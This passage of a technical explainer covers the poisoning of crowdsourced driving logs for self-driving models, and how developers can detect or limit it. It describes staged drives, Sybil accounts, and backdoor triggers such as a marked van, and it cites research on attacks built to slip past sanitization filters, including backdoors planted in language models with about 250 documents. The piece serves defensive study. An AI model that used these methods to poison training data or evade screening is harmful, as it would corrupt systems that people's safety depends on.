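A developer could estimate a separate offset for each firmware version and subtract it. But an attacker with many accounts could report the same unusual version for all of them, and the software might then treat the false data as a firmware bug and correct for it. Without other evidence, one person's fake accounts can look the same as a batch of faulty dashcams.

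### Developers want unusual driving

Models learn little from routine driving, so developers search their recordings for the unusual driving that a behaviour test would flag. Washabaugh's *NVIDIA Unveils Open Physical AI Dataset to Advance Robotics* says that typically just 10% of collected driving data goes into training because much of the footage is uneventful. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Model Development* lists rare events among the things its data curation should cover. According to Teslarati, Elon Musk said that only one in 10,000 miles driven with Tesla's software is useful.

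*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for one such search at Waymo. The search started with 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. Automatic rules selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that. The rules look for events such as aggressive cut-ins, debris on the road and pedestrians behaving unexpectedly. The resulting dataset includes hard braking and swerving.

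Karpathy's *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (2025), a European patent owned by Tesla, describes how cars can search for training data themselves. The company sends each car a small classifier trained to recognise something the company wants more examples of. The classifier scores the camera images, and the car uploads data that scores above a threshold. Uploading can also depend on other conditions, such as whether the driver-assistance system recently disengaged. Tesla's actual practice may differ from what the patent describes.

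The patent's main example is a tunnel exit, where a car's GPS position is particularly likely to jump. A developer who collected logs from tunnel exits and then rejected those with jumping positions could discard much of the data the cars were instructed to collect.

Companies that sell crowdsourced footage advertise rare events too. NATIX's examples include a vehicle that stops in a live lane without warning, much like the staged drive. Bee Maps' *900,000 Driving Videos Exposed a Fundamental Problem in AI World Models* (2026) advertises clips of swerving and harsh braking, with satellite and inertial data attached.

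One of Bee Maps' clips also shows how a genuine event can fail a physics check. The company describes an emergency stop on a Los Angeles freeway and gives the deceleration as 1.4 m/s², which is gentle braking. But according to the positions published with the clip, the car averaged about 107 km/h over one four-second interval and 23 km/h over the next, so it must have braked at a peak of at least nearly 6 m/s². The company may have averaged the deceleration over a longer period, but a simple consistency check would still flag the clip.

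Selecting rare events can also make poisoned clips a larger share of the training set. In the earlier example, the 180 staged clips made up less than 0.02% of a million clips. If the developer kept only the most unusual 0.1%, or 1,000 clips, and all 180 staged clips were among them, their share would rise to 18%.

### False alarms in a million clips

Suppose a developer screens a million clips, of which 1,000 are poisoned, with a test that detects 95% of poisoned clips and wrongly flags 7% of honest ones. These illustrative rates come from the project page of Shen and colleagues' traffic-light detector, *V2I Defense*. Nobody has shown that a test of driving logs would achieve them.

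The test flags 950 of the poisoned clips. It also flags 69,930 of the 999,000 honest clips (7%), so only about 1.3% of its 70,880 alarms are correct.

In general, if π is the share of clips that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

dπ / [dπ + f(1 − π)]

| Poisoned clips per million | Detection rate | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
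|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 7% | 950 | 69,930 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 3.2% | 987 | 31,968 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 180 | 95% | 7% | 171 | 69,987 | 0.2% |

The rates in the second row come from *From Physical to Cyber* (2016), which tested a way to detect false speeds in car-insurance data. They apply to single data points, and a clip contains many. If each data point independently had a 3.2% chance of a false alarm, a clip with 20 data points would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm.

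Running a second test on the flagged clips would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. With the same 95% and 7% rates, it would leave about 900 poisoned clips and 4,900 honest ones, so about 16% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But an honest emergency stop is likely to register as unusual on any test of driver behaviour, so two such tests would probably make many of the same mistakes.

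If the developer rejected every flagged clip, it would lose only 7% of the honest data, but that 7% would not be a random sample. If 1,000 of the honest clips showed the rare events the developer most wanted, all 1,000 could be among the 69,930 false alarms.

### Ways to reduce the false alarms

One remedy is a noise model that allows for large errors. Li and colleagues used a logistic model, which gives each satellite reading the weight tanh(r/2)/r, where r is the reading's residual divided by the scale of the noise. A reading that fits perfectly gets a weight of 0.5, and one with r = 10 gets 0.1. Compared with ordinary least squares, this cut the typical position error by 11% at the waterfront, 31% beside the high-rise and 14% among the high-rises, where the error was still 113 metres. The method works better when large errors are occasional than when most readings at a site are bad.

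In a simulation, assuming too little noise harmed the position estimate more than assuming too much. But in a security test, assuming too much is riskier, because it lets an attacker introduce larger errors without being detected. At three standard deviations, the threshold would be 55 metres at the waterfront but 214 metres among the high-rises. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* that a bell curve wide enough to cover the rare large errors is much too loose for the ordinary ones. Their combination of two curves gave error limits 15% to 47% tighter than older methods.

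Engineers can also model how driver errors persist, as Zhang and colleagues do. If each residual has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, subtracting 0.9 times the previous residual leaves values that are uncorrelated. This corrects the false alarm rate, but it also removes most of a steady false deviation, as if it were an ordinary driving habit. Relative to the noise in each reading, the deviation becomes less than a quarter as large as before.

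Another remedy is to set different thresholds for different streets, devices and weather. This would help in Hong Kong, where the noise varies a lot over a short distance. But each combination needs enough honest data to set its threshold, and a rare road in rare weather would have very little. Even with more than 50,000 readings per site, Li and colleagues decided not to fit separate error curves for satellites at different heights in the sky, because each group would have had too few readings.

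The threshold may also depend on suspect data. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes a detector that uses the largest observed difference between GPS and the car's own sensors as its threshold. A single poisoned log in the data used to set that threshold could raise it for every later log.

Human review is more practical than the number of false alarms suggests. Reviewing 70,880 clips at a minute each would take one person about 1,180 hours, or 30 weeks of full-time work. Developers already do something similar. In *nuReasoning* (2026), software scored more than 100,000 clips for unusual events, and experts then confirmed about 82% of the clips it selected.

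However, those experts were judging whether an event was significant, and a staged event can be significant. Reviewers might notice that the braking behind the van was needless but might not think it serious. Waymo's raters, who scored possible paths out of ten, took off two points for a safety violation but only one for unnecessary braking. A path whose only fault was needless braking would normally score nine, and six was enough to count as safe and feasible. A reviewer who saw one staged clip at a time would also have little reason to notice the marking on the van.

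The developer could instead keep suspicious clips but give them less weight in training. In the van example, 181 of the 200 clips with the marking show hard braking. If each of those counts for a tenth as much as a normal clip, the weighted share with hard braking falls from about 90% to 49%, still far above the honest 5%. The same rule would also reduce the weight of clips from drivers who had a good reason to brake. Without any staged clips, it would lower the share with hard braking from 5% to 0.5%, so the model would learn that hard braking is ten times rarer than it is.

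## What screening of incoming driving logs can catch

Suppose a contributor approaches a stop sign at 54 km/h, brakes at 3 m/s² for five seconds, waits for two seconds and drives on. Before uploading the log, the contributor edits the speed record to show the car rolling past the sign at 18 km/h. A model trained on enough logs like this might learn not to stop at stop signs.

### Comparing the channels of one log

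The edit is easy to detect if the contributor changed nothing else. The accelerometer readings add up to a loss of 15 m/s, but the edited speed falls by only 10 m/s. An accelerometer that reads 0.05 m/s² too high would explain just 0.25 m/s of the 5 m/s difference. The car's GPS position stays the same during the two seconds it waits, although at the edited speed of 18 km/h it would have moved 10 metres. The video, recorded at 20 frames a second, shows a motionless road for 40 frames.

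Software like that behind *comma 1M* could make all these comparisons at once. *A Commute in Data* (Schäfer, Santana and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar method that comma.ai used for an earlier dataset, comma2k19. A type of Kalman filter combines inertial readings and raw satellite measurements with distinctive points in the video, such as the corner of a sign, tracked from frame to frame. The software uses the estimated motion to predict where each point should appear in the image. The distance between the predicted and actual positions is the reprojection error, which is a residual like those in a power grid.

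The estimated position error was about 0.6 metres in each horizontal direction for a car with its antenna on the roof, and 1.3 metres for one with the antenna behind the windscreen. The camera's direction was accurate to about 0.25 degrees, and an error of that size would misplace a sign 50 metres ahead by about 20 cm. These figures come from a motorway in California, so errors would probably be larger among tall buildings.

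Schäfer and colleagues measured accuracy and did not test tampering. comma2k19 would suit a tampering test better than *comma 1M* because it includes the raw readings as well as the fused estimates.

A developer should therefore run the check when a log arrives and keep the raw readings, which cost little to store. Six inertial readings, taken 100 times a second and stored in four bytes each, come to 144 kilobytes a minute. Readings for all 153,000 hours of NATIX's footage would take about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

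Researchers have tested parts of this check against false GPS signals. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* describes simulated attacks on recordings from a Honda test car. The thresholds for disagreement between GPS and the car's own sensors were 1.79 metres and 2.91 m/s, so a speed wrong by less than 10 km/h would pass the speed threshold. *GPS-IDS* (2024) used real spoofing and a physical model of the vehicle's steering, but the test vehicle drove in a circle at no more than 9 km/h. Both tests falsified only the GPS data, whereas a contributor can edit every channel in a log.

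To hide the edit at the stop sign, the contributor would have to change the speed, GPS and inertial readings, then produce video that matches the altered speed. Driving past the sign without stopping and uploading the genuine recording would be easier. Checks within one log are therefore useful against careless edits, but a determined attacker can avoid them by staging the drive.

### Plausibility checks on messages between vehicles

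Most research on false vehicle records concerns the short radio messages in which connected cars announce their position and speed. *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) provides 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg, each lasting 100 seconds, so that researchers can compare detection methods on the same data. Between 10% and 30% of the vehicles sent false positions.

Researchers tested four simple checks. One compares a vehicle's claimed speed with the speed implied by its last two positions. Another flags vehicles that have barely moved, and a third flags positions too far away for the radio message to have reached the receiver. The fourth, which flags vehicles that suddenly appear nearby, never outperformed the others.

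| False position | Speed check | Minimum-movement check | Radio-range check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same place | Poor | Good | Good |
| True position plus a fixed offset | Useless | Useless | Poor |
| Random place anywhere | Good | Useless | Good |
| Random place near the vehicle | Fairly good | Useless | Poor |
| Stops changing after a while | Fairly good | Good in dense traffic | Poor |

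The random positions resemble the output of a broken GPS receiver, so the speed check's success in catching them suggests that it can also find ordinary faults. The fixed offset moved every position by about 290 metres but did not change the distance between successive positions, so neither the speed check nor the movement check could detect it. A driving log with the same offset would show a consistent trip in the wrong place.

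The speed check also raised false alarms when honest drivers braked at traffic lights, because each vehicle sent only one message a second. If a car brakes at 6 m/s², its average speed over the last second is 3 m/s higher than its current speed, and this difference exceeds the strictest threshold of 2.5 m/s. With ten positions a second, the difference would be only 0.3 m/s. Detailed driving logs therefore allow much tighter checks than radio messages. The radio-range check has no direct equivalent for an uploaded log, though Hivemapper's record of nearby hotspots serves a similar purpose.

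Many later detectors learn from examples instead of using fixed rules. *A Survey on Machine Learning-based Misbehavior Detection Systems for 5G and Beyond* (2022) describes several that use positions, speeds and changes in both. Such detectors might recognise only the attacks in their training data. Ying, Feng and colleagues trained a detector on two attacks and tested it on those and six others, in a simulation of a road with a signalised junction (*Modeling and Detecting Falsified Vehicle Trajectories Under Data Spoofing Attacks*, 2024). It was highly accurate on both groups and outperformed several simpler methods. Choosing inputs based on knowledge of traffic and vehicles was important to the result.

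Yang, Ying and colleagues, in *Anomaly Detection Against GPS Spoofing Attacks on Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, instead learn a model of normal driving from demonstrations and look for departures from it. This approach needs trustworthy demonstrations, which a developer may not have if all of them come from the contributors under suspicion.

The newest test data more closely resemble edited logs. *VeReMi NextGen*, by Hermann, Remmers and colleagues (2026), covers city and motorway traffic with three types of driver. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), 15 attacks alter the messages after the simulation has recorded them, much as a contributor might edit a log. But the traffic is still simulated, and the messages contain no video.

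*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) also uses simulated VeReMi data. One of its attacks delays messages without changing their contents. The equivalent for a driving log would be an old trip with a new date. Its speed, GPS and video would all be consistent with one another, though the video might reveal the trip's age by showing a shop that has since closed.

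### Comparing the log with other drives

Where trusted roadside sensors are nearby, they can expose invented trips and Sybil vehicles. *Malicious attack detection based on traffic-flow information fusion* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2022) combined vehicle messages with road-detector data and identified Sybil attacks with over 90% accuracy. The method does not need cars to observe one another, which would help where few contributors are on the road at once.

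Other contributors' video can help check a new log, even if they drove past weeks earlier. Schäfer and colleagues describe a way to improve maps by averaging the estimated positions of landmarks over several drives, then recalculating each camera's position from those averages. A developer could also compare drives this way to screen logs. A log with a 290-metre offset would show the wrong buildings for its claimed position. If someone had removed a stop sign from the video, earlier clips of the junction would still show it.

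Comparing a log's landmarks with those in other drives works best on busy roads. comma2k19 contains 2,019 minutes of driving on a 20 km stretch, probably more than 100 passes over most points, while a residential street might have one or two. A missing landmark only justifies a second look, because a truck can hide a sign and road crews sometimes remove one. A staged drive would pass this check because all the landmarks would be in the right places.

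### What a contributor's history shows

Developers can also give more weight to contributors whose earlier data agreed with other people's. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied this idea for tasks in which several workers estimate the same number. One standard method gives each worker the weight

w = ln(total squared error of all workers ÷ this worker's squared error)

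The software measures the errors from the current weighted averages, then recalculates the averages and weights until they settle.

Suppose five contributors each report speeds on 100 roads, with a typical error of 2 km/h. If one of them adds 15 km/h to every report, their weight falls below 2% of an honest contributor's. If they add it on only one road, their weight is still about three-quarters of an honest contributor's. A good history is therefore weak evidence that any single log is honest, and the driver behind the marked van could have years of honest trips.

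Fang and colleagues found that carefully chosen false values could greatly increase the errors even when only 10% of workers were malicious. They proposed two defences:

1. Divide the workers into groups, calculate a weighted average for each group, and take the median of those averages.
2. Estimate how much each worker influences the results, and remove suspicious workers before calculating the averages.

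Both defences substantially reduced the errors. However, the tasks had numerical answers that workers could estimate independently. Two honest drivers can choose to brake at different times, so disagreement is weaker evidence against a driving log.

### Signed recordings and chain of custody

A signature can show that nobody has changed a recording since the device saved it. When a dashcam saves a clip, a chip inside it calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and signs the hash with a secret key stored on the chip. The developer checks the signature with the matching public key. If the contributor edits the speed at the stop sign after the dashcam saves the clip, the check fails.

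Chain of custody extends this protection to later steps. Each company that handles the clip adds a signed record of what it received, what it changed and what it passed on. This is the most direct defence against an intruder at a supplier. But the developer must still verify the dashcam's own signature, because an intruder might be able to sign as the supplier.

Signing driving logs mainly requires extra hardware and record-keeping. Every device needs a protected key, and the manufacturer needs a way to cancel stolen keys. Compressing a video or blurring faces changes the file, so the company has to keep the original or sign a record of each change. Labels added later need their own signatures.

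A digital signature does not show that the signed data is true. Van der Heijden and colleagues make this point about vehicle messages, which already have standards for digital signatures, and so does *VeReMi Extension*, a later version of their dataset. A dashcam can sign a false GPS position if someone feeds it synthetic satellite signals, and it can sign a video of a screen placed in front of its lens. It will also sign a recording of a staged drive, and that signature is correct because the drive did take place.

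Signing devices can have flaws. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its image-signing service after a photographer found that one of its cameras could put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken.

Signed hardware also makes Sybil vehicles harder to create, since 60 fake contributors would need 60 working keys instead of 60 email addresses. This protection depends on how the network assigns identities, because connected cars may change certificates regularly to prevent strangers from tracking them, and a car that holds several valid certificates could pretend to be several cars.

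### Removing outliers before training

If a log passes these checks, the developer can still compare it with the rest of the training data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage an attacker could do to a simple classifier after a filter had removed outliers. One of the filters they studied removed any example too far from the average of its class.

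Suppose an attacker adds poisoned examples equal to a share ε of the clean data, and the filter accepts only examples in a set F. For any model parameters θ, the combined loss is at most

L(θ) + ε × max ℓ(θ, z), for z in F

Here L is the average loss (a measure of error) on clean data, and ℓ is the loss on one poisoned example. Training finds the parameters with the lowest combined loss, so the smallest value of this expression is a limit on the damage. A stricter filter makes F smaller and lowers the limit, but it also removes more honest data.

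The limit on the harm from poisoned data was low for a dataset of handwritten digits, but for film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The strongest guarantees assumed that the filter used averages from clean data. When the attacker could influence those averages, protection could be much weaker.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) then designed attacks to pass such filters. With 3% poisoned data, they raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of the film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. The attacks beat filters based on nearest neighbours, training loss and the main directions of variation in the data. Older attacks that did not account for the filters had failed.

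Part of the method was to place poisoned examples close together so that none looked isolated. Sybil vehicles can achieve a similar effect by confirming one another's reports. The experiments used simple classifiers, but they are strong evidence that a filter should not be judged only by how well it stops attacks designed without it in mind.

Checking labels separately has a similar limit. Parsons and Li list four earlier backdoor attacks on lidar systems, all of which relied on false labels or altered boxes around objects. A second person labelling the same scans might notice those changes, but not a clean-label attack like Parsons and Li's.

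### Looking for poisoned logs during training

Researchers have since looked for traces that poisoned examples leave in neural networks. One method is to track the training loss, which is −ln p when the model gives the recorded outcome probability p. In the example of the marked van, a staged clip has a loss of 3.0 under a model trained only on honest clips. After the model has learned from all 180 staged clips, that loss falls to 0.1, while an honest clip without hard braking has a loss of about 2.4. Filtering out high-loss clips at that point would remove the honest ones.

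Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) found in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that image classifiers often learn backdoored examples unusually quickly. Their method isolates the examples whose loss drops fastest, then trains the model to forget the backdoor. But a driving model may also learn to cruise along an empty motorway very quickly, so a developer would need another way to separate easy driving from poisoned driving.

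Another approach is to estimate what would happen if the developer removed a log and retrained, much as Shen and colleagues recalculated a signal plan without each suspicious car. To avoid retraining for every log, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, approximate the change in loss on a test example as

(1/n) × g_testᵀ M⁻¹ g_log

The two g terms measure how the loss on the test example and the loss on the log change with the model's parameters. M describes the curvature of the average training loss, and n is the number of training examples. A large negative value means that removing the log should improve the prediction.

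The developer needs a test example that reveals the harm, such as a clip behind the marked van with no reason to brake. Even then, each staged clip has little influence on its own. Removing one of the 180 lowers the share of clips with hard braking only from 90.5% to 90.45%, whereas removing all of them lowers it to 5%. Grouping the clips by contributor would help if they all came from one account, but much less if they came from 60. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) also found that influence-function estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks.

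Tran, Li and Madry (2018) look for a group of poisoned examples in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a model on all the data and record its internal representation of each example, which is a long list of numbers.
2. For each label, subtract the average representation and find the direction in which the examples vary most.
3. Remove the examples that lie furthest along that direction, then train again.

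This removed most of the poisoned images in their main tests. In driving data, the poisoned group would have to stand out from a lot of honest variation. Suppose 180 of 10,000 hard-braking clips are staged, and their representations are a distance d from the honest ones. They add about 0.018 × 0.982 × d² to the variance in that direction. This exceeds the honest clips' largest variance in any direction, σ², only if d is more than about 7.5σ. If the staged clips made up 20% of a smaller group, 2.5σ would be enough. Comparing clips of similar vehicles and roads would therefore help, but the developer has to choose the right comparison without knowing the trigger.

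Attackers can also make the groups overlap. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) did this in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* by including some images that had the trigger but kept their correct labels. Several defences that relied on separate groups then failed. In the van example, the attacker would include logs of ordinary driving behind vans with the marking.

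### Limiting each contributor's weight

A developer who cannot identify the poisoned logs can still limit each contributor's effect on the model. If all 180 staged clips came from one account, and the developer accepted at most three clips of similar situations per account, only three would enter the training set. Hard braking would then appear in 4 of 23 clips behind the marked van, or 17%, instead of 90%. But an attacker with 60 accounts could get all 180 accepted.

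The limit per contributor should probably be a number of logs, not a share of the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text. Nobody has shown that driving models behave the same way, but if they do, a limit of 0.1% per contributor would protect less as the dataset grew.

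*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes a method that guarantees a prediction will not change if the number of poisoned examples is small enough. It splits the training data into separate groups, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its group. For at least half of the test images, the prediction was guaranteed to stay the same after more than 500 poisoned examples were added to a dataset of handwritten digits, but after only nine on a harder dataset of small photographs.

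A developer could put all of one contributor's logs in the same group. If 80 of 100 models voted to drive normally and 20 to brake, an attacker would need at least 30 accounts, in different groups, to force a tie. But the developer would have to train 100 models, each on 1% of the data. If the data included only 20 honest clips of the marked van, at least 80 of the models would be trained without any.

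Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, tested a different kind of limit. In federated training, each vehicle calculates a change to the shared model and sends that instead of its driving data. Their filter keeps changes that are close to more than half of the others and picks the most central one. It then measures how far that central change is from the previous round's average, and averages all changes whose distance from the previous average is no more than a set multiple of that amount.

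The filter was tested on a digital twin, a simulation based on drone recordings of a motorway in Baltimore. Two of the ten simulated vehicles taking part in training (the agents) were malicious. With plain averaging, eight attacks cut the share of test scenarios without a collision from 100% to between 8% and 15%. With the filter, the share stayed at 100%, even when 40% of the agents were malicious, but it fell sharply once malicious agents were the majority.

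The filter also limited three backdoors to success in at most 3.5% of tests, compared with 82% to 90% under plain averaging. It wrongly excluded up to 3.8% of honest agents' changes. Running it took only about ten seconds for 2,000 rounds of training. But its performance depended heavily on its settings. Raising the multiple from 10 to 100 cut the collision-free share to 23% under one attack.

The digital twin supplied varied situations for training and testing but did not check whether any vehicle's data were true. A developer with a central collection of logs could calculate a separate change for each contributor and apply the same filter. However, changes from honest contributors would probably agree less than in the experiment, where all the agents learned to avoid collisions on the same simulated motorway. Real contributors drive in different countries and weather, so the filter might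 exclude the only one who drives on snow.

### Screening before generating more data

Developers often augment a dataset by adding artificial examples. Some earlier studies found that this can dilute poisoned data, because a generator tends to reproduce the most common features. Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, found the opposite with three-dimensional shapes like those a lidar measures.

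The researchers poisoned one of two object classes by randomly deleting half the points from some of its training examples. They then trained a classifier either on those examples or on new ones produced by a generator trained on them. The table shows how many more objects the classifier missed because of the poisoning, as a share of all test objects.

| Training examples poisoned | Without generated examples | With generated examples |
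|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

Only half the test objects belonged to the poisoned class, so the last row means the classifier missed roughly an extra 12% and 35% of that class. The shapes came from computer-made models, not road scans, and Lazrag and colleagues tested only one generator. Still, the result is a good reason to screen logs before using them to generate more data. A developer should also record which logs went into each generator. Otherwise, rejecting a poisoned log later would leave the data generated from it in the training set.

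### Which checks work against which false data

In the table below, "tested" means researchers have run a relevant experiment, often in simulation or on another kind of data. "Inferred" means the answer follows from how the check works, without a direct test.

| Check | Faulty sensor | Invented trip | Coordinated Sybil vehicles | Altered video or labels | Staged real drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
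| Agreement within one log | Usually works (tested) | Works on crude fakes (inferred) | Works on crude fakes (inferred) | Works on careless edits (inferred) | Fails (inferred) |
| Other drives and roadside sensors | Works with good coverage (inferred) | Often works near trusted sensors (tested) | Often works near trusted sensors (tested) | May reveal missing objects (inferred) | Fails (inferred) |
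| Contributor's history | Works on repeated faults (inferred) | Limits new accounts (inferred) | Limits new accounts (inferred) | Little help (inferred) | Little help (inferred) |
| Signed hardware and chain of custody | Fails (inferred) | Works unless the sensors receive false signals (inferred) | Makes each identity cost more (inferred) | Works on edits after signing (inferred) | Fails (inferred) |
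| Outlier and training-time filters | Work on large errors (inferred) | Little help if realistic (inferred) | Little help if realistic (inferred) | Mixed results (tested) | Probably little help (inferred) |
| Limits on each contributor's weight | Reduce the harm (inferred) | Reduce the harm from a few accounts (inferred) | Fail against a majority (tested) | Reduce the harm from a few accounts (inferred) | Reduce the harm from a few accounts (inferred) |
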